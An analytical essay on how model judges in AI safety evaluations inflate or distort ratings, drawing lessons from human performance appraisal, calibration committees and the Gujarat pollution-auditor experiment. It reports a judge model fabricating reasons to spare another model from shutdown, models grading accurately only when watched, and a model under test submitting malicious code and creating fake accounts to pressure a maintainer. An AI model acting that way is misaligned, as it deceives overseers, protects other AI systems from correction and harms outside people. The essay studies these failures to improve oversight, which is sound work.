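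A consistently generous judge could have affected the reported level of automation much more than the trend. Suppose the degree of automation follows a bell curve across tasks, and the judge rates every task a quarter of a standard deviation too high. The true share would then be 0.5% in February, rather than the reported 1%, and about 19% in August, rather than the reported 26%. The increase would still be very large. But a change of judge between the two months, or a change in how Anthropic selected the tasks, could distort the trend.

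Outside evidence also suggests rapid change, though it measures something else. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani report its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Readers can check only part of the reasoning because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

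Anthropic's figures on its own oversight are harder to interpret. In August its monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or roughly 20,000. The low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the system missed most of what they did wrong. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, but, according to IT之家, only the 50 or so most urgent reach a person. To estimate what the systems miss, people would also have to read a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged.

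### Weak evidence for a correct verdict

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were too coarse and had framing problems. Anthropic's summary also counted one missing answer as a "no", which presumably made the model look less capable and therefore safer. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

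On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But it agreed, based on later evidence, that the risk was very low. That evidence included its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic had judged its own product on weak evidence, with an error that probably favoured it, but on METR's assessment it would have been wrong to infer from this that the model was dangerous.

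## Remedies that change how the judge rates

Employers have spent decades trying to get better ratings from the same supervisors by redesigning forms, training people to use them and asking for written reasons, with disappointing results. *Background to the Debate (Pulakos)* records a 2015 debate in which the appraisal specialists Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane argued that employers had misdiagnosed the problem. They said that most supervisors were able to rate accurately but had reasons not to, and that clearer forms and training don't remove those reasons.

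There is little evidence that model judges, unlike supervisors, have motives of their own in ordinary grading, but plenty that they misread criteria. Training and better rating forms may therefore help models more than they helped supervisors.

### Keeping the purpose out of sight

Ratings tend to rise when pay depends on them, so an employer could collect one set for pay and another for feedback. Meyer, Kay and French proposed this in 1965, but few employers do it. A 1989 survey cited by the National Research Council documented 20 uses of appraisals and found that most organisations used theirs for many purposes at once. Supervisors would also have good reason to doubt that a form was only for feedback, since 89% of companies link pay to ratings, according to Colquitt and colleagues.

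The purpose of a rating can also change which evidence a manager uses. *Rapid evidence assessment of the research literature* (Barends, Janssen and Marenco, 2016) describes experiments in which managers rating someone for development considered both good and bad work. Managers deciding on a promotion tended to consider only the bad work and to compare it with a threshold. Ratings for feedback therefore differ from ratings for pay in the evidence used, as well as in how inflated they are.

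A developer can hide the stakes from a model judge by leaving out the sentence in the prompt that states them. This takes no extra work, but the expected gain is small because stating the stakes had only a small effect on average.

The judge may still guess the stakes. Even under Gupta and colleagues' neutral prompt, judges saw requests for harmful help and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe". A capable model could infer that it was taking part in a safety evaluation, and that such evaluations affect whether a model gets released. Any leniency due to that guess would have been present under all four prompts, so the experiment could not detect it. A developer could test for it by mixing the chatbot's phishing emails with emails that people wrote and describing the job as sorting mail. The developer would then check whether the judge flags more of the chatbot's emails than before under the same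 criteria.

Appraisal researchers have also tried hiding the score from the rater. On a forced-choice form, the supervisor picks which of three or four equally flattering descriptions fits the employee best, and somebody else works out the rating. The equivalent for a model judge is a list of factual questions, such as whether the answer contains a complete message and whether the message asks for a password. A program then combines the replies into a verdict. The judge may infer which replies count against the chatbot, but its prompt doesn't need to include the rule or the pass mark.

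### Blind grading in a new conversation

A supervisor nearly always knows whose work she is rating, which exposes her to biases that examiners can avoid by marking papers without knowing who wrote them. Barends and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 40 studies in which raters gave higher ratings to people they liked. They also describe an experiment in which people gave higher ratings to someone they had selected themselves.

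That second bias resembles self-attribution bias in models. The remedy is to start a new conversation and put the action in the user's turn, which requires one more call to the model. This let models that had just written a patch tell working patches from failing ones almost perfectly. It is probably the clearest success among the remedies borrowed from human grading.

Khullar and colleagues tried several wordings in the new conversation, including requests to judge "objectively" and "fairly", and ratings hardly changed. They did not report whether such requests help when the judge rates an action in its own turn, where there is more bias to remove.

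A judge that rates in a new conversation may also lack facts it needs, such as whether the user had allowed an agent to send a document. The developer has to copy these facts into the judge prompt, but can leave out the agent's own explanation of why the action was fine, since judges of agents tend to believe such claims.

Hiding the author's name achieves much less. The judges that Ansari and colleagues tested favoured their own medical answers even though they saw no names and the prompt told them not to infer who had written each answer. The bias also persisted when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without written criteria, so the criteria were not causing it.

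Blinding works well against the effect of position in the conversation but poorly against a preference for familiar text, because a judge can favour familiar wording without being told who wrote it. A developer could have another model paraphrase every answer first, but paraphrasing might improve a clumsy phishing email or remove the part that made it dangerous.

### Anchored scales and worked examples

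An anchored scale describes the behaviour that deserves each score, so that a 2 for "dependability" means the same to every supervisor. Developing one is slow because several groups of employees have to collect and check examples of good and bad work. The benefit has been small. The National Research Council found that the format of a scale makes very little difference as long as its headings and scores are clearly defined. By 1980 two leading researchers on rating scales, Landy and Farr, were calling for a moratorium on further work.

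Frame-of-reference training teaches raters a shared standard. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer explains the headings on the rating form and describes good and poor work under each one. The raters then watch a video of someone at work and rate that person's performance, and the trainer tells them which ratings are correct and why.

This training makes people more accurate, at least in experiments. A 1994 meta-analysis by Woehr and Huffcutt put the improvement at 0.83 standard deviations. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) included over four times as many studies. It estimated the improvement at 0.50, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve, an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations makes the average trained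 rater more accurate than 69% of untrained ones.

More accurate ratings can still be inflated. Roch and colleagues found that training improved some kinds of accuracy more than others, and that differential accuracy was one of the most improved. This measure depends on how closely a rater's scores for different people correlate with experts' scores for the same people, so it would stay the same if the rater added one point to every score.

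Individual studies of rater training have had mixed results. In Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' experiments with 85 students and 42 employees, raters who received a combination of four kinds of training came closest to the experts when rating an employee's ordinary tasks, but only 15 of the students were in that group. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or none before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, though a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate one.

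Results are worse in organisations, and Colquitt and colleagues conclude that no type of training has markedly improved ratings there. This fits their diagnosis, because the raters in most of the experiments were judging strangers on video and had no reason to misreport what they thought.

A model judge is in much the same position as those people, and a developer can put the whole training session in its prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did roughly this when they had ten models rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, each of which fifteen people had rated from 1 to 7. The basic prompt contained only a short instruction and the scale. The most detailed prompt described what each score meant, set out principles and a procedure, and gave examples on which people had largely agreed.

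With the detailed prompt, the judges' average bias fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points, and their agreement with people rose from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect. With a shorter prompt that included three examples, agreement was only 0.916. When the same models rated whether sentences' tone was positive or negative, agreement was already 0.96 with the basic prompt, and more detail made no difference.

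Most of the improvement on toxicity came on one confusing scale, from −3 to 3. Judges using this scale overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to the seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that zero looks like "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. A judge might therefore give a harmless sentence 0 when it should give −3. The detailed prompt reduced the problem by explaining the numbers.

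Worked examples help mainly when a judge has misunderstood what the developer wants. Appraisal researchers reached a similar view of training supervisors to rate staff. Examples can probably help safety judges more than training helped supervisors, because safety criteria are often debatable.

Examples can also narrow a rater's attention. The National Research Council warns that supervisors may watch only for the behaviours described on the form. A judge whose prompt contains four kinds of phishing email might likewise overlook a fifth. A developer can test for this by removing one kind from the examples and measuring whether the judge detects it less often.

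### When the judge becomes too strict

Some courses train raters only to avoid common errors, including leniency. Raters who take such a course give fewer high ratings but can become less accurate, because some of the people they rate deserve high ratings. Telling a language-model judge to be strict carries the same risk.

The cost is easy to underestimate in a safety evaluation, because most answers are harmless. The reported failure rate has two parts:

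reported rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If only one answer in 200 is harmful, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can outweigh a large improvement in detection, because that rate applies to the other 199 answers.

The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff used to mark exam answers show how this could happen. The detailed prompt hardly changed the total number of mistakes, but it reduced wrong acceptances from about 17 to 11 in 600 answers and increased wrong rejections, which correspond to false alarms, from about 4 to 10.

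Suppose that half of those 600 answers were wrong, and that a safety judge made each kind of mistake equally often. The developer uses it on 1,000 answers from a fairly safe chatbot, of which 5 are harmful:

| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged, on average (of 5) | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Harmless answers flagged, on average (of 995) | 13 | 33 |
| Reported failure rate (true rate 0.5%) | 1.8% | 3.8% |

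With a pass mark of 2%, the chatbot passes under the basic prompt and fails under the detailed one, although the judge given the detailed prompt catches almost no additional harmful answers. The developer might then train the chatbot to refuse harmless requests, or decide that the judge is useless and replace it with a lenient one.

A judge that returns a score from 0 to 100 is easier to correct than one that returns only "safe" or "unsafe", because the developer can move the threshold until both error rates are acceptable on human-labelled answers. Human raters gain little from more than five categories, according to the National Research Council. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were slightly less biased on finer scales (0.08 points) than on coarser ones (0.15), but the coarser scales included a confusing one, from −3 to 3, which may account for much of the difference.

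### Written reasons

Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability*, had 247 students play a manager in two sessions over two weeks. The students watched short videos of four imaginary subordinates. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing rated the subordinates more accurately.

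Requiring a written justification can make a rater think harder, or it can discourage a particular rating by adding work. The managers in Padgett's study, for example, avoided the top overall rating because it required an explanation. Only the harder thinking could help with a model judge, because extra writing doesn't deter a model from giving a rating.

Having judges reason more has not helped much so far. Changing the amount of reasoning had no consistent effect on self-attribution bias or on leniency in marking exam answers. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. On the HarmBench answers, stakes statements lowered its share of unsafe verdicts by 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 points for the other two judges. The judges are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of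 reasoning, but there is no sign that reasoning made DeepSeek-R1 less sensitive to the stakes statements.

A language model writes its output in order, so its reasons can affect its verdict only if they come first. Reasons that follow the verdict can at best explain a decision the model has already made. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) notes a similar weakness in people, who may spend their effort rationalising a decision when they have to account for it.

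Reasons written before the verdict can influence it, but a judge can also invent reasons to fit a predetermined verdict, as Gemini 3 Pro did when a low score would have shut another model down. A developer can test whether the reasons constrain the verdict by editing them to support "unsafe". If the judge still outputs "safe", the reasons are not controlling the result.

A demand for evidence can also favour one verdict. A judge can justify "unsafe" by quoting the offending sentence, and a program can confirm that the sentence is in the answer. No single quotation can justify "safe", because the judge has to show that nothing in the answer is harmful. If the developer requires a quotation only for "unsafe", the judge may call an answer safe when the harm is spread over several paragraphs. Padgett's university put the burden of evidence on the favourable rating instead. A developer could likewise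 require a safety judge to go through every part of every criterion before it answers "safe". This would at least address a common error of model judges, checking only one part of a criterion that has several.

Written justification therefore transfers only partly. It gives the developer something to check, but it is weak evidence that the judge rated carefully.

### Audits and rewards for accuracy

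An employer can make a supervisor answer for her ratings to her own boss, who may care more about accuracy than the employee does. Barends and colleagues report that a rater's personality influences ratings less when accountability is high. But accountability also makes raters pay attention to what the boss seems to want. In one of Mero and Motowidlo's experimental conditions, students learned that their subordinates' earlier ratings had been too low. Those who had to justify their own ratings rated the subordinates more favourably than those who did not.

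This agrees with Tetlock's finding that people think hardest when they don't know the views of the person they answer to. A senior manager who wants accurate ratings should therefore announce a review without saying what she expects to find.

The same advice probably applies to model judges, which tend to agree with whoever writes the prompt. A model judge has no career to protect, but telling it that someone will audit its verdicts can still work as an instruction. If the warning says only that auditors will look for missed harmful answers, the judge may flag more answers, harmless ones included. A better warning would give missed answers and false alarms equal weight. A developer could compare the two warnings, along with an irrelevant note of the same length, by testing each on answers that people have already labelled.

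An audit warning could also make a judge look more accurate than it is if a developer includes the warning when it checks the judge but leaves it out of the real evaluation. Some models in the shutdown tests reportedly graded accurately only when they thought people were watching.

Raters may also expect a reward instead of a review, as some participants in *The social context of accountability* did. Paying for accuracy worked well in the MTurk experiment, but few employers can do the same. Colquitt and colleagues add that most organisations offer few concrete rewards for accurate ratings and rarely penalise inflated ones.

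For a model, the closest equivalent of such a reward is training on labels that people have verified. Each time the judge's verdict matches the label, training makes similar verdicts more likely. This could work better than paying a supervisor, because payment only adds a motive that competes with the supervisor's motive to be lenient, while training can remove the model's tendency to rate leniently. It is also affordable, since people can label a few thousand answers once and the developer can reuse the judge.

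The labels have to resemble the answers that the judge will later see, or training can make it much too strict. Suppose half of the training answers are harmful, but only 2.5% of the chatbot's are. An answer that the judge considers 60% likely to be harmful is 1.5 times as typical of harmful answers as of harmless ones. Among the chatbot's answers there are 39 harmless ones for every harmful one, so the true probability is

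1.5 / (1.5 + 39) ≈ 3.7%

A judge that flags everything above 50% would flag this answer, although it is about 96% likely to be harmless. The threshold would have to be 97.5% for the judge to flag only answers that are more likely harmful than not. Developers can correct for this by moving the threshold if they know roughly how common harmful answers are. They also need a separate set of labels to check the result, because a judge can match its training labels without being accurate on other answers.

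### Forced distributions and rankings

A forced distribution prevents rating inflation by setting a quota for each rating. If only 20% of staff may get the top rating and 10% must get the bottom one, even a supervisor who is determined to be lenient can't give everybody a high mark. General Electric adopted forced ranking in the 1990s.

It also introduces errors, especially in small teams. Suppose a company wants to identify the weakest 10% of its staff and assigns people to teams of ten at random. About 35% of teams will contain nobody from that group, and 26% will contain two or more. If every supervisor has to give exactly one bottom rating, the number of bottom ratings will match the number of weak employees in only 39% of teams.

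Staff also dislike forced distribution. Barends and colleagues describe an experiment in which people thought it less fair when the ratings were used for administrative decisions, particularly if the employees had performed similarly. On the other side of the 2015 debate, Adler, Campion and Grubb pointed out that some companies that claimed to have abolished ratings had dropped only the forced distribution, because of how employees reacted to it.

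A forced distribution would prevent a safety evaluation from measuring how often a chatbot fails. A judge that had to mark exactly 2% of answers unsafe would report a 2% failure rate for every chatbot.

Developers more often use a milder version, in which the judge chooses the safer of two answers or ranks several. This also rules out general leniency, since the ranks of eight answers average 4.5 however generous the judge is. But the judge can still put the wrong answer first, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed stronger self-preference when comparing answers than when marking them singly.

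Rankings also can't show that any system is safe enough. The National Research Council distinguishes norm-referenced appraisal, which compares employees with one another, from criterion-referenced appraisal, which compares each employee with a standard, such as a pass mark. Three chatbots that help with 10%, 20% and 30% of phishing requests would rank in the same order as three that help with 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, so a chatbot could rank first and still help with one request in ten.

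Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. A common way to turn them into scores assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two systems' safety scores. If both scores rise or fall by the same amount, b − a does not change, and neither does any predicted result. The comparisons contain information about differences in safety but none about its overall level. They can tell a developer which of two versions to prefer, or whether an update made things worse.

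To connect a ranking to a standard, the developer has to include something whose safety it already knows. For example, people could choose a barely acceptable answer as a reference, and the judge could compare each of the chatbot's answers with it. Any answer less safe than the reference would fail, and the developer could compare the failure rate with its pass mark. The reference answer serves as an anchor on a rating scale, and whoever chooses it decides how strict the evaluation is.

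## Remedies that change who rates and who checks

An employer can also let the supervisor keep rating and have other people review her ratings. Many large companies use a calibration committee for this, in which managers compare different supervisors' proposed ratings and change those that look too high or too low.

### Calibration committees

Demeré, Sedatole and Woods (2019), in *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems*, collected more than 1,300 evaluations over three years from a multinational company whose committees consisted mostly of managers one level above the supervisors. According to *Employee Appraisals and the Calibration Process*, an article by the same researchers in Strategic Finance, the committees changed about a quarter of the ratings, and about 80% of the changes were downward. The reductions were larger than the increases.

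When a committee lowered an employee's rating, the supervisor tended to propose a lower one the following year. But the final ratings were more compressed than the proposed ones, because the committees mostly pulled high ratings down towards the middle.

A lower rating isn't necessarily more accurate. A committee can see that one supervisor is more generous than her colleagues, but not that all of them are too generous. Committees also know less about the work than the supervisor does. Demeré and colleagues found that committees were less likely to change the rating of an employee far below them in the hierarchy.

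Some committees also hold supervisors responsible for the ratings they propose. Grabner, Künneke and Moers (2020), in *How calibration committees can mitigate performance evaluation bias*, analysed the records of 952 supervisors at a professional services firm. The committee settled the staff's ratings first, then sent the supervisors out of the room and rated them too. Supervisors were 13% more likely to get a 3 or less out of 5 if the committee had cut their proposed ratings by more than the average amount, and 37% more likely if they had submitted ratings in advance only for their best people.

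Supervisors whose ratings the committee had cut heavily were about 50% less likely to have them cut heavily again the next year. Some of that drop would have occurred anyway, since an unusually generous year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Three years of data were also too few to study learning properly. The firm tended to promote supervisors who spread their ratings widely, which it took as a sign of skill, but a wide spread can also come from random mistakes, as it did in the MTurk experiment.

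An online experiment in *Calibration Committees and Rating Distribution Guidance Effects on Leniency Bias* (Patterson, 2023) found signs that supervisors gave more generous ratings, especially to low performers, when they expected a committee of their peers to review those ratings. Perhaps they expected the committee to lower them. Guidance on how ratings should be distributed weakened the effect. *Peer-Level Calibration of Performance Evaluation Ratings* (Bol, de Aguiar and Lill, 2019) also describes a conflict of incentives in calibration, because the people comparing the ratings have their own interests.

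A developer can copy the committee by having several model judges rate the same answers and checking whether any of them is more lenient than the rest. It could also hold the team that set up the evaluation responsible if a later check shows that the score was too high.

### What extra raters add

In *Multi-Rater Performance Evaluations and Incentives*, Ockenfels, Sliwka and Werner (2024) tested whether several raters are more accurate than one, and why. Workers counted the digit 7 in blocks of numbers. Supervisors saw only readings of the true score that contained random error, with a standard deviation of three blocks. Some supervisors rated alone with one reading, some rated alone with three, and some worked in groups of three, where each member had one reading and the group agreed on a rating by chat.

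In the second half of the experiment, when the worker's pay depended on the rating, single supervisors with one reading were wrong by 2.37 blocks on average, groups of three by 1.75, and single supervisors with three readings by 1.52. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The improvement came from the extra readings, and group discussion added nothing measurable.

This is discouraging for panels of model judges, because all the judges on a panel normally read the same answer. Adding judges therefore provides no new evidence of how the chatbot behaves, and can help only if the judges make different mistakes about what they read. To get more evidence, the developer would have to collect more answers or look at something the judges haven't seen, such as what happens when somebody runs the code.

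Extra raters also create a new source of inflation if they rate one another. *You Rate Me and I'll Rate You* (Artz, Deller and Leonelli, 2025) used data from an online retailer where colleagues' ratings affected pay and careers. When two employees rated each other, their ratings were about 0.2 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, higher than one-sided ratings.

Employees who rate each other may give higher ratings simply because friends choose each other as raters, so the researchers looked at pairs in which a supervisor had vetoed one of the two ratings. The remaining rating was still higher than usual, but not as high as when both employees rated each other. The increase was also larger for pairs who rated each other again in the next period. Employees who gave a colleague a 1 or a 2 did not get significantly higher ratings in return. These results suggest that some employees were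 trading favours.

Agents that review each other's work, or two developers that test each other's models, could end up in the same position. The simplest precaution is to assign reviewers in a circle, so that A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose that five judges mark the same answers, and that we know from human labels where each of them went wrong. If they always go wrong on the same answers, their errors have a correlation of 1, and the other four judges are useless. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation is 0. In between, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

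independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent judges is 5 / 3, or about 1.7. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because this number cannot exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2.

Several recent studies have applied the formula to model judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had judges choose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their verdicts with those of 100 people per item. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for an online shop.

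| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: 5 open-weight models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same study: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three models on pairs of answers from a safety collection | 0.60 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

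The strongest judges shared the most errors, although they came from three different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between frontier models from different providers as between models from the same provider. Choosing judges from competing developers may reduce self-preference, but it apparently does little to make their errors independent.

A panel of weaker and stronger models is more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five open-weight ones, the panel was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges on the safety pairs, and its majority vote was right 71% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were also right 71% of the time on average when they judged alone. The majority vote of these three was right 68% of the time, but with 300 pairs, the difference from their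 average could be chance.

In Kohli's main test, the panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made little difference. A panel that does about as well as its best member is still useful, because a developer doesn't usually know in advance which judge is best. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its members.

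Asking one judge the same question several times helps even less. In Yang, Hou and Yang's *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

Developers also have to be careful about how they count verdicts. Ten judges marking the same 100 answers produce 1,000 verdicts, but the sample is still 100 answers. Hossain and colleagues simulated tests of that size comparing two systems and treated every verdict as a separate observation. In up to 28% of the tests, one system looked significantly better when a correct analysis found no significant difference.

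### Leniency that survives the vote

The formula describes random error, which shrinks when the developer averages scores from more judges. Averaging doesn't reduce leniency that all the judges share.

Averaging helps with leniency that differs from judge to judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff built panels of two to five judges for rating toxicity and tone, and the average size of the bias fell with each added judge, most of all with the second. Panels whose members also used different prompts and scales did better than those that varied only the model. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it.

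A majority vote can even make shared leniency worse. Suppose three judges each catch 40% of harmful answers, and their misses are independent. At least two of them have to catch an answer for the panel to flag it, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 35%

So the panel is more lenient than any of its members. With judges that each catch 80% of harmful answers, the same vote would raise the detection rate to 90%. A vote makes the judges' usual verdict more likely, so it helps only if they are usually right about harmful answers.

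Safety judges share some weaknesses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges on answers in Chinese, and all seven missed most of the harmful answers that hid their message in a certain kind of wordplay. No vote among the seven would have caught many of these answers.

A developer could instead flag an answer whenever any judge objects. Three independent judges that each catch 40% of unsafe answers would together catch 78%, but if each also wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the panel would wrongly flag nearly 6%. That error rate is acceptable only if people review the flagged answers before anyone calculates a failure rate.

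*aipsy-judge* (2026), which deals with the psychological safety of chatbots, argues against averaging when one judge's safety verdicts are far out of line with the others'. The outlying judge may be wrong, or it may be the only one that detected the danger, and somebody has to read the chatbot's answers to find out which.

### Checking a sample by hand

If people label some of the answers, a developer can estimate how often the judge goes wrong and correct the reported rate. Besides the detection rate, this needs the judge's specificity, the share of safe answers that it marks safe, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Rearranging the formula for the reported failure rate gives

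true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges and shows how to calculate the remaining uncertainty.

The correction is only as good as the two error rates that go into it. Suppose people checked a judge last year and found a detection rate of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The new version of the chatbot words its harmful answers more carefully, so the judge now catches only 60% of them. If 10% of its answers are really harmful, the judge will report

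0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

| Detection rate used in the correction | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 80%, from last year's check | 5.5 / 75 = 7.3% |
| 60%, the current value | 5.5 / 55 = 10% |

The uncorrected figure happened to be nearly right because the missed answers and the false alarms almost cancelled out. Correcting it with last year's detection rate made it much less accurate and made the chatbot look safer than it was.

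Lee and colleagues point out that the human-labelled sample may contain a different share of bad answers than the real evaluation. The correction still works as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they may differ. Fiedler had a Mistral model mark two other models' answers to biology questions and calculated the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. It was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting one model's score with the judge's error rates on the other's answers could reverse the comparison between the two models and produce a confidence interval that made the wrong result look certain.

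A check therefore has to use the same version of the judge, the same criteria and the same surrounding text as the real evaluation, and answers from the model that the judge will rate. The people who label the answers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first, because this pulls them towards agreeing with the judge. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdicts, and the paper acknowledges this effect.

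That study also shows that correcting with too few labels can produce impossible rates. Its estimate of specificity for one collection used three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

Safety evaluations are especially exposed to this problem because failures are rare. Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 80% flags 3% of a chatbot's answers, and the test allows a failure rate of up to 2%. If the judge's specificity is 99%, the corrected failure rate is 2.5% and the chatbot fails, but if it is 98%, the corrected rate is 1.3% and the chatbot passes. To know a specificity of 99% to within half a point either way, people would have to label about 1,500 safe answers, and the whole phishing evaluation contains only 1,000.

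For an evaluation of that size, checking the verdicts directly is easier. People could read all 30 flagged answers and a random 200 of the 970 that the judge called safe. Suppose they find that 20 of the flagged answers and one of the 200 are harmful. One in 200 suggests about 5 missed answers among the 970, which makes 25 harmful answers in total, or 2.5%. This estimate is rough, because finding one in 200 is consistent with anywhere from almost no missed answers to about 27, so the true rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 4.7%. But the labels come from the evaluation itself, so nobody has to assume that the judge behaves as it did last year.

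### Who picks the auditor, and who pays

Human labels don't help much if the labelers want the chatbot to pass, or work for somebody who does. The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors then visited a random sample of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

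Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false reports gave readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. But the size of the effect suggests that most of the false reports were due to the auditors' incentives rather than poor instruments.

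Outsiders could look for the same clustering just below the limit in AI evaluations. If many developers publish scores that barely pass and almost none publish scores that barely fail, somebody is probably adjusting the scores or leaving out the failures.

Repeat measurements may be harder to apply to chatbots. One visit to a factory chimney is enough to expose a false reading, but a chatbot's failures are scattered over many answers. If a developer's judge missed 15 harmful answers in 1,000, an inspector who reread 50 of the 1,000 at random would have about an even chance of finding at least one of them. Rereading 200 would raise the chance to about 96%.

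### Outside evaluators of AI in late 2026

Most outside evaluation of AI still resembles the old system in Gujarat in that the developer usually decides who gets access to the model.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Outside AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator | The plant | A random draw | Usually the developer |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer, a government or donors |
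| Who repeats the measurements | Hardly anyone | Other inspectors, on a random sample | Hardly anyone |

The law leaves developers a good deal of choice about using outside evaluators. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for such models agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest ones. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

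The newest agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is weaker still. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9, 2026, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. As long as each company decides where testing is appropriate, it can leave out the model that most needs testing.

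Some outside evaluators don't depend on developers for money. The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute, for example. But they may still need a developer's goodwill, because a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. Random assignment would remove that pressure only if developers had to give access to whichever evaluator was selected.

### What developers do better themselves

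There are good reasons not to leave all evaluation to outsiders. A developer can examine a model's internal activity and training data, and can test unfinished versions every day while there is still time to change them. An outside group given two weeks before a release may find a problem only once it is expensive to fix. Developers also employ many of the people who know best how their models fail.

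Secrecy is a harder problem, because a thorough test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon produces material that very few people should see. Commercial secrets matter too. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic's research had to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic had removed.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that the developer could keep running its own evaluations while an outsider chooses at random which ones to repeat. Someone other than the developer would pay for the repeats. The outsider would need access to the stored answers and the model, and cleared staff could handle the dangerous material on the developer's premises. Repeating a sample costs far less than repeating every evaluation. It also gives the developer's staff a reason to get the numbers right the first time, as the threat of a repeat visit was meant to do for the auditors in Gujarat.

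### Two reports on one incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In October, both organisations published their own investigations.

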